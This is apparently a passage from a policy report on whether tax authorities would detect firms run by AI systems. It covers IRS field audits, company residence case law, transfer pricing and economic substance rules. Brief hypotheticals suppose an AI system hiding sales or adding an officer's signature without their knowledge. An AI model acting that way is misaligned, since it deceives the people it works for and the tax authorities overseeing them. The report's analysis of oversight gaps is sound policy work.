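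While AI-run firms were rare, even a well-trained model would mostly flag ordinary firms. Suppose 1,000 of the 5.1 million S corporations were AI-run, and a model flagged 90% of them and only 1% of the others. It would flag 900 AI-run firms and about 51,200 ordinary ones, so about 1 in 58 flagged firms would be AI-run. Auditing every flagged firm would take about eight times as many audits as the IRS has opened on S corporation returns for 2021.

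If 100,000 S corporations were AI-run, the same model would be right about 64% of the time. So it would become useful only after AI-run firms were common. By then it might need retraining, because firms with human managers would also be spending more on AI and less on staff.

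## What does an auditor learn about who runs the business?

An examiner who follows the IRS's instructions for a field audit asks who approves a company's spending, who signs its checks and who keeps its books. If an AI system does any of these jobs, a company that answers truthfully will probably mention it. The examiner has much less reason to ask who sets prices or picks staff. An AI system that made those decisions and left the payments to people could easily go unmentioned.

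The IRS's instructions for examiners are in its staff handbook, the Internal Revenue Manual. Examiners sometimes do less than they should, as the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found with officers' pay in S corporations.

### From the first letter to the opening interview

When the IRS picks a small corporation for a field audit, the examiner first studies the return for items that seem large, unusual or questionable. If an audit seems unlikely to change the tax much, the examiner can close the case without contacting the company. Otherwise, *4.10.2 Pre-Contact Responsibilities* (2025), a chapter of the IRS's manual, requires the examiner to make first contact by post, generally with the officer who signed the return or another officer. The letter asks the company to call within 14 days.

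During that call the examiner verifies the caller's identity, explains which issues the audit will cover, and asks what records and accounting software the company uses and who will attend the first meeting. The examiner then sends a list of documents to have ready. Examiners don't normally use the call to check figures on the return, so they are unlikely to learn much about management from it.

A company with no human in charge might first seem strange to an examiner when it doesn't reply. The examiner would try again by phone and certified mail, and could then issue a summons or, after giving notice, question third parties such as the company's bank. But companies fail to reply for many reasons. In simpler audits held at an IRS office, the examiner may just disallow the deductions in question, leaving the company owing more tax, and never learn why it didn't reply.

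If the company replies, examiners should next hold an opening interview, face to face whenever possible. For a corporation, the IRS's *4.10.3 Examination Techniques* (2025) tells them to interview a current officer "with the most knowledge of the business operations". Examiners should ask questions that call for a full account, follow up incomplete answers, and ask how the officer knows what they state as fact.

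That last technique could expose an officer who only signs things. Suppose an examiner asks why a company's repair costs doubled, and the officer replies that the old contractor had become unreliable. If the examiner then asks how the officer knows, one who had just approved an AI system's choice would have to say that the system had reported it. But the manual also tells examiners to plan interviews around only relevant topics, so the choice of contractor would come up only if it helped to explain a figure on the return.

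### When an accountant or lawyer can speak for the company

The company can send a lawyer, an accountant or another authorized representative to the interview instead of an officer. The IRS cannot make the officer come too unless it issues an administrative summons, which is a formal order to testify or produce records. An officer who attends alone can stop the interview by asking to consult a representative. The examiner must then allow at least 10 business days, unless a summons or court order required the interview.

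Examiners are supposed to check that a representative has first-hand knowledge of the company's bookkeeping and daily operations. If the representative can't answer basic questions, the examiner asks for the officer to attend voluntarily and can issue a summons if the officer doesn't. An outside accountant who knew a shop's ledgers well but not how it chose its stock might still satisfy an examiner who only needed to understand the ledgers.

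In most partnership audits, the examiner asks the partnership representative which staff know the business best, so the partnership has a large say in whom the examiner meets.

If a representative keeps missing appointments or withholding records, the examiner can deal with the taxpayer directly. With a supervisor's permission, the examiner can also tell the taxpayer that the representative is causing unreasonable delay, according to FindLaw's *Internal Revenue Code § 7521. Procedures involving taxpayer interviews*. The same section exempts criminal investigations from these interview rules.

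The IRS can summon employees and bookkeepers, as well as officers, and make them testify under oath (CPA Practice Advisor, 2019). A shop assistant who took instructions from an AI system all day might be a better witness than the owner about who runs the business.

But the IRS can't use a summons to satisfy general curiosity. According to the IRS manual, it should normally issue one only when it lacks the information and the witness won't provide it. If the witness still refuses, the government has to ask a federal court to enforce the summons. To be enforceable, a summons must, among other conditions, have a proper purpose and seek information that might help show whether the return is accurate, according to *IV.B.2. Summons*, an archived guide. An examiner who only wanted to know whether AI ran a company would struggle to meet these conditions, but would have a good case for asking what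 the company's only officer did all year if they doubted that the officer's work justified a $150,000 salary.

### Questions about spending, payments and the books

The manual recommends that examiners tour the premises of every business entity after the interview, though they can skip the tour if the cost outweighs the benefit. In one of the manual's examples, an examiner noticed a billboard on the roof of a pharmacy and discovered that the owner had not reported the rent from it. In another, an examiner at a car dealership asked what was upstairs and found a large stock of parts that was missing from the return.

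Examiners this observant might well notice that the staff of a shop like Andon Market answered to an AI system. But the examiners in the manual's examples were looking for assets and income. A company that operates online may also have little for an examiner to tour.

The IRS requires examiners to check for online income in every business audit, even one limited to a few issues. It could presumably add a standard question about AI management, but the tax reason for asking would be less obvious than it is for online sales.

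The part of a field audit that comes closest to asking who runs the company is the review of internal controls. These are the procedures that protect a business and keep serious errors out of its accounts. Examiners must evaluate them for every type of business return. At a minimum, they should learn "by whom, with what, how many, where, when and how" the company does business. The manual lists specific tasks and tells examiners to find out who does each one, including who:

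- opens the mail and deposits the money
- approves spending, both regular and extraordinary
- writes and signs the checks
- prepares the invoices and makes the entries in the books
- receives the bank statements and reconciles them with the books.

Examiners should also learn how the company deals with suppliers, management, pricing and employees from day to day.

Examiners ask these questions because someone who controls every stage of a payment can make a mistake, or steal, and then hide it. If several people share the work, the examiner can trust the books more and test fewer transactions. An AI system that approved purchases, paid for them and recorded the payments would have the combination of duties that worries examiners, so they would have a tax reason to ask about it even if they had no interest in AI.

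In a small company, an examiner expects one person to be in charge of nearly everything. According to the manual, owner-managers usually control such businesses through direct supervision, so an owner who says "I approve everything" will sound normal.

The examiner then checks the company's statements by following sample transactions through its records, from an order to the final entry in the ledger. This can involve bank statements, invoices and contracts. If shares have changed hands, the examiner may also read the minutes of board meetings. An AI-run firm could leave unusually good evidence, because AI systems often work through written instructions and messages. An examiner who asked for the correspondence behind a large purchase might find that an AI system had negotiated it.

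A business with computerized accounts must also keep a complete description of the computerized part of its accounting system. An AI system that kept the books ought to appear in that description. But most businesses use accounting software, so an examiner might not see the difference between a program that sorts expenses and one that decides what to buy.

At the closing conference, the examiner discusses any proposed changes to the tax. The company can agree by signing a form. If it disagrees, the IRS sends it a "30-day letter", according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *Audit Roadmap* (2021). The audit file should contain notes on the company's daily operations and internal controls, so an examiner who had heard about an AI manager might well have recorded it there. The examiner would have no reason to mention it in the report to the company unless it affected the tax.

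### What a truthful officer would say

The table gives plausible truthful answers for the three degrees of AI control. The details would vary from firm to firm.

| Question | AI advises | AI decides and people sign | No person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves spending? | The owner | The owner, or the AI system below some limit | The AI system |
| Who signs checks? | The owner | The owner | No one, if all payments are electronic |
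| Who keeps the books? | A bookkeeper | A bookkeeper or the AI system | The AI system |
| Who can explain an odd expense? | The owner | The owner, after asking the AI system | Perhaps an outside accountant |

Where AI only advises, the audit would reveal that the company uses software, and there would be no AI-run firm to discover.

When AI makes a company's decisions and people sign off on them, what an examiner learns depends largely on how the company pays its bills. If the AI system can spend money without asking anyone, the examiner should find this out by asking who approves spending. If the owner confirms each payment, the owner can truthfully answer "I do", even after never rejecting one. The examiner might then learn about the AI system only by pressing for the reasons behind a purchase or by asking what the owner does to earn a salary. The owner could answer every other question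 truthfully without mentioning that AI sets the prices and chooses the staff.

An AI-run firm with no people involved would be the easiest to recognize in an audit, because the examiner needs a human officer to interview and someone must have signed the return. A person who had lent their name to the company and knew nothing about it would probably struggle to answer questions about its daily operations. The hardest firms to recognize are therefore those where people still sign, as they have in the best-documented trials of AI management.

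Knowingly making a materially false statement to an IRS examiner is a federal crime, even without an oath, and the maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. A lie under oath can also be perjury. If an officer claimed to approve payments that an AI system had made alone, the lie could well be material, because examiners use such answers to decide how closely to check the books. But if the examiner never asks who sets the prices, the officer generally has no duty to volunteer that information.

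### Audits by letter and audits of very large companies

An audit by letter would reveal much less about who runs the business. The examiner only decides whether the documents the company sends support the return. A receipt can prove that a company bought a delivery van without showing who decided to buy it. If the issue becomes too complex or the examiner suspects fraud, the case should move to a face-to-face audit. The IRS plans to do only a small share of its corporate and partnership audits by letter, so this limit matters most for sole owners who report a business on a personal return.

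In audits of very large companies, the IRS has far more expertise but often a narrower focus. It assigns a team that can call on economists, engineers and computer specialists. The team organizes its work around particular tax issues, an approach described in the IRS's *4.46.3 Planning the Examination* (2016). IRS instructions from the same year require the team to discuss its position with the company and explain the law behind it before formally proposing an adjustment. If the company does not hand over documents, the team sends a delinquency notice, then a letter warning of a summons, and then the summons.

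An audit team might spend months on the price one subsidiary charged another for a patent. It could read the contracts, interview the people involved and learn in detail how the company set the price. If an AI system had set it, the team would have a good chance of finding out. But if the company also closed a factory that year and the closure raised no tax issue, the team could finish the audit without learning who made that decision.

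Even audits of large businesses involve less work than the size of the business might suggest. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) covers audits of partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners. Examiners charged an average of 345 hours to each audit, or about nine weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over 614 days. These partnerships held an average of $818 million in assets in 2019, and nearly a third had 20 or more layers of ownership. Tracing where the income went could take up much of the examiners' time.

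IRS officials also told GAO that they generally do not examine why a business chose its legal form, although they can act if they suspect an abusive tax purpose. They would probably treat the choice of an AI manager the same way.

### How investigators have uncovered hidden control

When the tax does depend on who is in control, US investigators have sometimes looked past the official managers. In the 1990s the Texas businessmen Sam and Charles Wyly moved stock options into a network of trusts and companies on the Isle of Man that professional trustees formally controlled. Investigators obtained records showing that the brothers' representatives sent the trustees "recommendations" about the assets, which the trustees nearly always followed. In 2016 a US bankruptcy court found that Sam Wyly had committed tax fraud and owed about $1.1 billion.

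Trustees who accept almost every recommendation are much like an officer who signs whatever an AI system proposes. The Wyly case suggests that written records can reveal this kind of arrangement even when all the formal documents name someone else. But the IRS, the Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission all investigated the brothers, and the court ruled about ten years after the Senate published its findings. Most small companies would attract far less effort.

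The IRS also looks for the people behind a company that has withheld payroll tax from its workers and not paid it over. Investigators routinely summon the company's banks for signature cards and corporate resolutions, and seek its contracts, leases and minutes, according to TaxConnections. These records show who had authority over the money, so investigators don't have to rely on the officers' word. But at a firm where people sign for decisions made by AI, the signature card would correctly name a person and wouldn't reveal the AI's role.

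LoPucki says front men usually confess to investigators, so officials can find out who is behind a front man if they have a reason to try. An ordinary audit gives them that reason only when control of the business affects the tax or when something in the books does not make sense.

### The chance that an audit would reveal AI control

The earlier examples assumed that an examiner would recognize AI control in 1 audit out of 10. That looks too low for a field audit of a small company whose AI system spends money by itself. The examiner has to ask who approves spending, can compare the answer with bank records, and can summon the staff if the answers are inconsistent. 1 in 2 might be a better guess. If people make every payment and the books are in order, 1 in 10 seems more reasonable, because the examiner has limited time and may never ask about anything else the AI system does.

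If examiners had a 50% chance of recognizing AI control in an audit, and audited partnerships at the 2021 rate, they would have about a 44% chance of recognizing at least one of 1,000 AI-run partnerships in a year, compared with 11% under the old guess. Their chance of recognizing a particular one within ten years would be only about 0.6%. Even if they recognized AI control in every audit, that chance would be at most 1.2%, because that is the chance that the partnership would be audited in that time.

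## When does tax law ask who makes a company's decisions?

Some tax rules depend on who runs a company, and officials applying them can spend years finding out. Most of these rules determine which country may tax a profit, so they matter to businesses that operate across borders and rarely to a single shop like Andon Market. The rules' drafters assumed that the decision-makers would be people.

### How a country decides that a company is resident

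A country usually taxes a resident company on its worldwide profits, and other companies only on what they earn locally. In the US, a company's residence normally depends on where it was incorporated. A company formed in Bermuda is foreign for tax purposes even if its managers live in New York, so the IRS can settle its residence without finding out who runs it. Some members of Congress have proposed treating large foreign companies as American if people manage them mainly from the US, but Congress has passed none of these bills.

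Britain treats a company as tax resident if it was incorporated in the UK, with certain exceptions, or if the central management and control of its business is there, according to HMRC's *INTM120030*, a page of the manual its staff use. According to HMRC's *INTM120060*, the control test now matters only for companies incorporated abroad and for a few British ones that fall under the exceptions. An ordinary British company would be resident even if an AI system ran it, so HMRC would have no reason to examine its management to decide where it is resident.

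The control test comes from the 1906 case *De Beers v Howe*. De Beers was a South African company with its head office, mines and shareholders' meetings in South Africa. But most of its directors lived in England, and at meetings in London the directors decided on diamond contracts, the use of profits and most spending. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a company resides where its "central management and control actually abides", which for De Beers was London. The people in South Africa ran the mines and decided on wages and materials, but that did not make the company resident there.

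In the best-documented trials, the AI systems look more like the mine managers than the London directors. Luna runs Andon Market from day to day, but Andon Labs decided to open the shop and paid for it. Since the test concerns the highest level of control, Andon Labs would count as the decision-maker. An AI system would matter to the test only if it also made decisions such as whether to borrow, buy another company or close the business.

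### A board that decides and a board that signs

Directors can hold all the legal power in a company and leave someone else to use it. The Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020) describes how British judges have dealt with this. In *Unit Construction v Bullock* (1959), the boards of three Kenyan companies were supposed to run them from Africa, but they stood aside and the parent company's directors made the important decisions in London. The House of Lords held that the companies were resident in the UK, even though the London directors had no right to manage them. Viscount Simonds, one of the judges, said that if he disregarded what the London directors had done, he would be left with "a company without any central management at all".

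*Wood v Holden* (2006) had the opposite outcome. Under a tax plan devised by accountants in Manchester, a Dutch company bought shares for £23.7 million and resold them three months later for nearly £30.8 million. Its managing director, a company in the ABN AMRO banking group, signed documents the accountants had prepared. The Court of Appeal held that the Dutch company was resident in the Netherlands because the accountants had proposed and advised but not dictated, and the managing director had decided to sign. The managing director could have asked more questions first, but its decision still counted even if it was poorly informed. The High Court judge in the case had accepted that it would be different if directors signed "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are".

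*Development Securities* shows how little separates the two outcomes. In 2004 a British property group set up three companies in Jersey to enlarge a tax loss by buying assets for more than they were worth. The Upper Tribunal's *Development Securities v HMRC* (2019) records that three of the four directors were Jersey professionals, one of whom sat on the boards of 300 to 400 companies. The boards met five times in under six weeks, and then the Jersey directors resigned. The First-tier Tribunal, where British tax appeals begin, found that the directors had checked whether the plan was legal but had otherwise just done what the parent wanted, and it held that the companies were resident in the UK. The Upper Tribunal disagreed, but the Court of Appeal restored the first decision, according to Devereux Chambers' *Court of Appeal reinstates First-tier Tax Tribunal's decision*.

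Australian courts use the same test. In *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), several foreign companies had made profits on Australian shares. Three of them claimed that a director in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, made all their decisions. The trial judge found that an Australian resident, Vanda Gould, made them, and that documents produced to support the director's account were contrived. "Nothing happened in Neuchâtel but the generation of pieces of paper," the judge concluded. The High Court of Australia upheld the finding that the companies were resident in Australia.

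The most recent large case, *Cogefin v HMRC*, involved no such forgery. Cogefin was a Bermuda investment company owned by the family trust of a Mr Ciardi, an investment banker living in the UK. In July 2026 the First-tier Tribunal held that Cogefin had been resident in the UK from 1999 to 2017. *FTT Releases Decision on Corporate Residence*, from Devereux Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented HMRC, reports that the Bermuda directors had left everything to Ciardi, from multimillion-pound investments to the payment of property taxes. Neither Ciardi nor the directors had deliberately failed to tell HMRC about the tax.

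*Location, location, location*, an account by the accountancy firm S&W, reports that the tribunal relied on 20,148 pages of correspondence. Banks often took instructions directly from Ciardi and collected the directors' signatures afterwards. The directors signed accounts without reviewing them and asked for approval on matters that were legally theirs to decide. The tribunal thought the witnesses were honest but gave their memories little weight, because the witnesses tended to describe what should have happened rather than what did.

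Judges in these cases looked for signs that the directors had exercised judgement. The Upper Tribunal gives a useful list of signs, although the Court of Appeal later overturned its result. Directors have probably given up control if they act against the company's interests because the parent tells them to, or if they knowingly decide without enough information. It helps if they would have refused to do something improper. Careful companies prepare evidence of this kind. At a 2025 congress of the IFA, an association of tax specialists, one participant in a role play described a system in which directors finalised every major decision at quarterly board meetings in the company's home country.

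### Where an AI decision-maker would be

Suppose the directors of a foreign company rely on an AI system for its largest decisions. If they study its proposals and sometimes reject them, the system has the same role as the accountants in *Wood v Holden*, and the company is probably resident where the directors meet. If they approve everything without reading it, the board is no longer making the decisions. When British and Australian judges have found this, they could name someone who had taken over, such as Gould or Ciardi, and say where that person was. If an AI system has taken over, there may be no such person, and the court could be left with the company that Viscount Simonds thought absurd.

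A court would probably try to avoid that by finding a person who had set the system's goals and could overrule it. But the test depends on what people actually do, so an owner who could intervene but never did might not be exercising central management and control.

In *AI and tax*, the Australian lawyers Geale and Varrasso (2026) expect AI to take over some high-level decisions as Australian boards and executives use it more. They warn that if those decisions amount to central management and control, a foreign company could become resident in Australia. Their argument works best if the people supervising the AI are in Australia, and is much harder to apply if nobody supervises it, because the software may run on servers abroad. They note that the US has 3,994 data centres and Australia has 268.

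Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) take a more radical view in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, the written version of the Marquette lecture on AI and tax. They argue that residence cannot be the basis for taxing an AI, because its programmers, owner and servers may be in three different countries while the AI itself "is not located anywhere". They would tax its income where its users are. Their argument is stronger for an AI system that is itself a taxpayer, as they propose, than for today's AI-run firms. A firm that operates through an ordinary company has a place of incorporation, and in most countries that is enough to make it resident.

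Even if the test gave no clear answer, an official applying it would have a good chance of discovering the AI. HMRC's *INTM120180* tells staff to establish who ought to manage the company, whether those people actually do, and if not, who does. It describes meeting the managers and examining records and correspondence as essential to a thorough review, and warns of "stooge" directors recruited for appearances. An official who read 20,000 pages of messages between a board and an AI system would be very unlikely to miss which of them was making the decisions.

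Such reviews are uncommon, though. HMRC's manual says there is often little to gain from challenging the foreign residence of a British group's subsidiary, because credit for foreign tax might cancel out the British bill. HMRC's *INTM120140* adds that HMRC would leave a company's claim alone given certain combinations of facts. In *Development Securities* in 2020, the Court of Appeal considered company residence for the first time in 14 years.

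Companies also do not routinely file the evidence. They state where they are resident, and officials ask for proof if they doubt the claim. A company that thinks it is resident abroad may not file a return, and two of the companies in the *Bywater* case did not. The tax authority then has to find the company before it can ask who runs it.

### When two countries claim the same company

A company can be resident in one country because it was incorporated there and in another because people manage it from there. A treaty between the two countries usually determines which of them may treat it as resident. Under many older treaties, that is the country with the company's "place of effective management", which is broadly where people make its key management decisions.

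The place of effective management can be the same as the place of central management and control, as both sides accepted in *Bywater*, but the tests differ. In *Haworth v HMRC*, a case about trusts, the taxpayers argued for using the test from *Wood v Holden* to find the place of effective management, according to the Upper Tribunal's decision. Irish Tax Review (2025) reports that in 2025 the Court of Appeal placed it in the UK, where the general management took place, rather than in the country where the trustees had been appointed. So a court applying a treaty may also look past the formal decision-makers, but it would still need to find the management somewhere.

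*Place of Effective Management as a Treaty Tie-breaker Rule* traces how the OECD dropped this tie-breaker from its model treaty in 2017. Many treaties now require the two tax authorities to agree on where a company is resident, according to BDO's *Corporate tax residence*. The OECD suggests that they consider where the board usually meets, where the chief executive works and where senior managers run the business from day to day. To get a ruling, a company would have to describe its top management to both authorities. That could be awkward for an AI-run firm, but only companies with two residences need one.

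### Transfer pricing and control over risk

Transfer pricing is the pricing of dealings between companies in the same multinational group. If a subsidiary in a low-tax country charges its sister companies a high price to use a patent, the group's profit moves to that country. Most countries therefore require groups to use the prices that independent companies would have agreed. To estimate those prices, officials need to know what each company does, what it owns and which risks it takes.

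Corporate groups can write contracts that assign a risk, and the profit that goes with it, to any subsidiary. The OECD's guidelines, which most large economies follow in some form, allow this only if the subsidiary could afford the loss and also controls the risk. A company controls a risk if it is able to decide whether to take it on and how to respond to it, and actually makes those decisions. The decision-makers need competence and experience in the area. Signing the documents or holding a meeting to approve what someone decided elsewhere is not enough.

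The guidelines take a similar approach to intangible assets such as patents, brands and software. The legal owner does not automatically keep the profit from such an asset. Officials first analyse which companies in the group develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit it, and who controls the risks of doing so. *Transfer Pricing 2026* (Mupela, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2026) discusses European cases in which courts wanted evidence of skilled staff, strategic decisions and oversight of risk, and repeatedly disregarded contracts that did not match what the companies did.

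Suppose a group's parent is in a country that taxes profit at 25%, and its subsidiary is in one with a 5% rate. The subsidiary put $100 million into an online retail business and books all $20 million of the business's annual profit. An AI system decides what the business sells, how much stock it buys and what it charges. The subsidiary's two employees, who are also its directors, sign whatever the system proposes.

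The result depends on who oversees the system, because signing is not control. If competent staff at the subsidiary oversaw it, the subsidiary could keep all the profit. If a team at the parent does, the subsidiary is entitled at most to a risk-free return on its money. At an interest rate of 4%, that return would be $4 million, and the other $16 million would belong to the parent.

| Who oversees the AI system | Subsidiary's profit | Parent's profit | Total tax |
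|---|---|---|---|
| Competent staff at the subsidiary | $20 million | $0 | $1.0 million |
| A team at the parent | $4 million | $16 million | $4.2 million |
| Nobody | No fixed answer | No fixed answer | No fixed answer |

The guidelines have no formula for the last row, where no company in the group both controls the risk and can afford to bear it. They regard this as exceptional because independent businesses would be unlikely to end up in that position. Tax officials are supposed to work out how it happened and then decide what adjustment would give a realistic price. If groups left many decisions to AI systems without real oversight, such cases could become common.

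The first two rows differ by $3.2 million of tax a year, so the parent's tax authority has a strong reason to find out who is in charge of the system. It would probably look beyond the contracts. A tax specialist in Financier Worldwide's *Navigating transfer pricing disputes* says that authorities are looking further into primary evidence and may seek interviews with management about what each company does. This enquiry seems more likely than any other an ordinary multinational might face to uncover an AI system making decisions.

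### What groups report about their managers and staff

Officials can start with the "local file" that the OECD recommends each sizeable company in a group keep. It describes the company's management structure, includes an organisation chart, and identifies the individuals to whom local managers report and the countries where those individuals have their main offices. The file comes closer than any ordinary tax return to describing who runs a company.

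Only some companies have to prepare a local file. Britain requires one from groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, and HMRC sees it only on request. Large groups in Australia submit theirs every year. In the US, companies keep comparable records to protect themselves against penalties and must hand them over within 30 days of a request. HMRC has also drafted regulations that would require companies to report specified information about certain cross-border dealings within their groups.

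The subsidiary in the example could truthfully submit a chart showing two directors and nobody below them. An official would want to know how two people ran a retail business that made $20 million. The file might mention the AI system where it describes the business or its important assets. But the description of management concerns individuals, so a group could leave the system out of that description without saying anything false.

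Country-by-country reports give officials a cruder clue. The largest groups file one every year, listing their revenue, profit, tax, tangible assets and number of employees in each country. If the subsidiary were the group's only company in its country, the report would show a profit of $10 million per employee. The OECD intends officials to use these reports to choose which groups to examine, and they are not supposed to adjust a company's tax based on the report alone.

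That figure could have the same innocent explanations as a small wage bill on an American return. The report also gives only one total for each country, so it would not show that an AI-run subsidiary had two employees if a sister company's factory there had 5,000. Newer EU rules also require many large groups to publish some of these figures, including employee numbers. For most of these groups, the first reports are due by the end of 2026. Journalists will then be able to look for the same oddities, but they will have the same difficulty explaining them.

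### Whether the rules need a human decision-maker

Tax specialists disagree about how well these tests will work with AI. Collier and van Elzelingen (2026) address the question most directly in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules*. They point out that the rules for dividing a multinational's income do not expressly require a natural person to make the important decisions. But the rules are based on the assumption that each decision belongs to an identifiable decision-maker who acts in a particular country. They argue that AI exposes an existing weakness, because the tests have always depended on identifying that decision-maker.

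Geale and Varrasso see the same gap in the Australian tax office's published list of the evidence it may want from groups that move intangible assets abroad. They argue that the list is based on the assumption that people make the decisions. They also expect companies to find it hard to document functions that they keep redesigning around AI. TaxTalk's *Transfer Pricing in the AI Era*, from South Africa, likewise argues that the analysis of who develops and exploits an intangible asset must adapt to autonomous systems.

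Others think the existing rules will do. In *No Need to Reboot*, Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026), four authors at the accounting firm KPMG, conclude that radical changes are unnecessary because companies selling access to generative AI do much the same business as other cloud providers, which tax authorities already know how to tax. That is persuasive about the sellers, but it does not settle what happens when a customer lets the AI run its subsidiary, which the article was not about. David Sites of the accounting firm Grant Thornton takes a middle position. He is quoted in Shaw's *Proactive AI governance needed for international tax challenges, experts say* as saying that existing rules still apply, but companies have to work out how they apply to a changed business.

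The OECD guidelines contain a better argument for this side than any of these writers makes. Under them, a company can hire someone else to handle a risk from day to day and still control it, as long as the company sets the objectives, chooses the provider, assesses whether the provider is meeting the objectives, and changes or ends the arrangement if necessary. An official could treat an AI system as the hired provider and look for the people who do those four things. *The impact of AI tools on transfer pricing and value creation* takes a related approach and focuses on who controls the risk of a group's investment in AI, since people still decide whether to pay for the system.

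This would work for most firms in which AI decides and people sign, as long as the people also check the results. It would fail if nobody could assess the system's decisions, perhaps because it makes thousands a day or analyses the market better than its owners can. Someone who only renews the subscription each year does little to assess those decisions. Collier and van Elzelingen therefore seem right about the extreme case, though defenders of the current rules seem right about most of the AI-run firms that exist now.

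### Economic substance rules in low-tax countries

Low-tax jurisdictions used to let companies book large profits there with little more than a mailing address. Under pressure from the EU and the OECD, many introduced economic substance rules from 2019. These rules apply to companies in particular lines of business, including banking, insurance, shipping, leasing, headquarters services and the holding of intangible assets, so they would not cover a local café or shop.

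In Jersey, a company covered by the rules must carry out its main income-earning activities on the island, with adequate staff, spending and premises there. People must also direct and manage it there. Its board must meet in Jersey often enough, with a quorum of directors physically present, and the minutes must record the strategic decisions. The directors must have the knowledge to do their job. The company answers questions about these requirements in its annual tax return, so Jersey's officials receive information about its management without opening an enquiry.

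An AI-run company might meet more of these requirements than one would expect. The law sets no minimum number of employees, and a company could argue that it needs very few because it uses an AI system. Its board could fly to Jersey, discuss the system's proposals and record in the minutes that it approved them. The company would find it harder to show that it carried out its main activities in Jersey if software did the work on servers elsewhere. Officials would also have an obvious reason to examine a return that reported high income and almost no staff.

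The Cayman Islands have similar requirements. Companies notify the authorities every year whether the rules apply to them, and those that must pass the test file a separate return. If a company fails, the Cayman authorities tell their counterparts in the countries where its parent and ultimate owners are resident. A company can avoid the test by being resident for tax in another country, which can depend on where its central management and control is. According to an article on Mondaq, many companies in the British Virgin Islands now have to determine where they are actually resident to comply with these laws.

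The rules are strictest for certain companies that hold intangible assets and earn income from them through their groups. Officials presume that such a company fails the test unless it proves otherwise. It must show that qualified full-time employees who live and work in the jurisdiction have a high degree of control over the asset's development and use. Here the law does, in effect, require human decision-makers, so a company whose software managed its patents would have trouble passing.

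The United Arab Emirates stopped requiring economic substance reports for financial years after 2022 because it was introducing a corporate tax. Companies in its free zones that want a 0% rate must still show adequate staff, assets and spending there. The UAE also treats a foreign company as resident if people effectively manage and control it from the country, so its officials now face the same questions about residence as HMRC's.

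The EU considered a rule that would have given tax authorities more information about who makes a company's decisions. In December 2021 the European Commission proposed the Unshell directive. It was aimed at companies that earned mostly passive income, such as interest and royalties, operated mainly across borders, and had outsourced their administration and important decisions. Each year these companies would have reported whether they had their own premises, an active bank account, and either a suitable local director or mostly local staff. The director had to be qualified and to use their authority "actively and independently". Directors who only signed what an AI system proposed could not honestly have claimed to do so. But member states could not agree on the details, and many thought the directive overlapped with existing reporting rules. EU finance ministers ended work on it in June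 2025.

### Two American rules about what people do

The US ignores management when it decides where a company is resident, but two of its domestic rules concern people's roles in a business. One limits the losses that owners can deduct from other income if they do not "materially participate" in the business. It mainly affects individuals, including sole owners, partners and S corporation shareholders. Sole owners answer a yes-or-no question about their participation on their personal returns each year, and the IRS can ask for evidence of the hours they worked.

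An owner who had handed the business to an AI system might still be able to answer yes, because there are several ways to qualify. One is to work more than 500 hours in the year, and another is to do substantially all of the work done by individuals. Only people's work counts, so an owner who spent 60 hours a year on a business with no other human workers might materially participate in it, even if an AI system did everything else. The hours would have to involve real work, since reading reports as an investor generally doesn't count unless the owner also takes part in daily management. The IRS could learn from the answer that the owner had done most of the human work, but not how much human work there was.

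The other rule, which is the basis for the payroll tax investigations described earlier, makes individuals personally liable for the unpaid tax. It can apply to any employer, but only after the tax has gone unpaid. IRS officers collect bank records and interview the people involved. They ask who set the firm's financial policy and who authorised payments to creditors, because someone who paid suppliers while the tax was overdue may be liable. If an AI system had chosen which bills to pay, a truthful witness would have to mention it. The officers would then look for a person who knew about the unpaid tax and had the authority to overrule the system, since they cannot collect the money from software.

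## What could a tax official do after noticing that AI runs a firm?

If the firm had reported its income correctly, a tax official could do very little. Neither the US nor Britain taxes a firm more heavily because an AI system makes its decisions, and their tax officials cannot order a firm to put a person in charge. In the US, secrecy law would usually also stop the official from telling another agency.

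### The tax bill when the return is correct

A C corporation pays the same rate of tax no matter who chooses its products and prices. It can deduct fees for an AI system on the same terms as other business costs. British corporation tax also doesn't depend on who makes the decisions.

An examiner might still find something to adjust, such as excessive pay for an officer who only signs documents, or software costs that the company should have spread over several years. But a company with a human manager would face the same adjustments.

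The closest thing in US law to a tax on replacing people is a limit on a deduction for the owners of S corporations, partnerships and unincorporated businesses. These owners can often deduct 20% of their business profit. For owners with high incomes, the deduction generally can't exceed half the wages the business pays, or a smaller share of its wages plus 2.5% of the cost of its equipment and buildings, whichever is greater.

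Suppose an S corporation makes a profit of $1 million for its only owner, after paying $400,000 in wages. Half the wages is $200,000, which is enough for the owner to deduct the full 20% of profit. If the company replaced all its staff with an AI system that cost $400,000 a year, and it owned no equipment, the owner would lose almost the whole deduction, which would cost about $74,000 at the top tax rate of 37%. The company would save at most $30,600 in payroll tax, so the total tax bill would still rise. But the limit depends on wages, so two human partners with no employees could also lose the deduction.

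### When someone has broken the law

Officials have much more power if the firm has broken a tax rule. If an AI system added an officer's electronic signature to a corporate return without the officer's knowledge, the IRS could argue that the company had never filed a valid return, and that the usual three-year limit on assessing more tax had therefore not started. A partnership in that position could owe a late-filing penalty of about $250 per partner per month, for up to a year, even if nobody had underpaid tax.

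An officer who signs a tax return knowing that it contains a material falsehood commits a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Inventing an officer, or lying about an officer's work to justify a deduction, could count as such a falsehood. Prosecutors would have to prove that the signer acted wilfully, which would be hard if the signer had trusted the AI system.

The same difficulty could arise with unreported income. The IRS can add a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax for negligence and 75% for fraud, but fraud requires an intent to evade tax. If an AI system hid some sales and no person knew, the IRS might struggle to prove fraud. It could still collect the tax, interest and probably the 20% penalty. British penalties for an inaccurate return also rise with the taxpayer's intent, from a maximum of 30% of the lost tax for carelessness to 100% for deliberate and concealed errors.

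If the firm didn't pay its taxes, the IRS could seize its bank balance and other property without first determining who had made its decisions. Seizure could shut down an AI-run firm, but a firm that paid its taxes would never face it.

### What American tax secrecy covers

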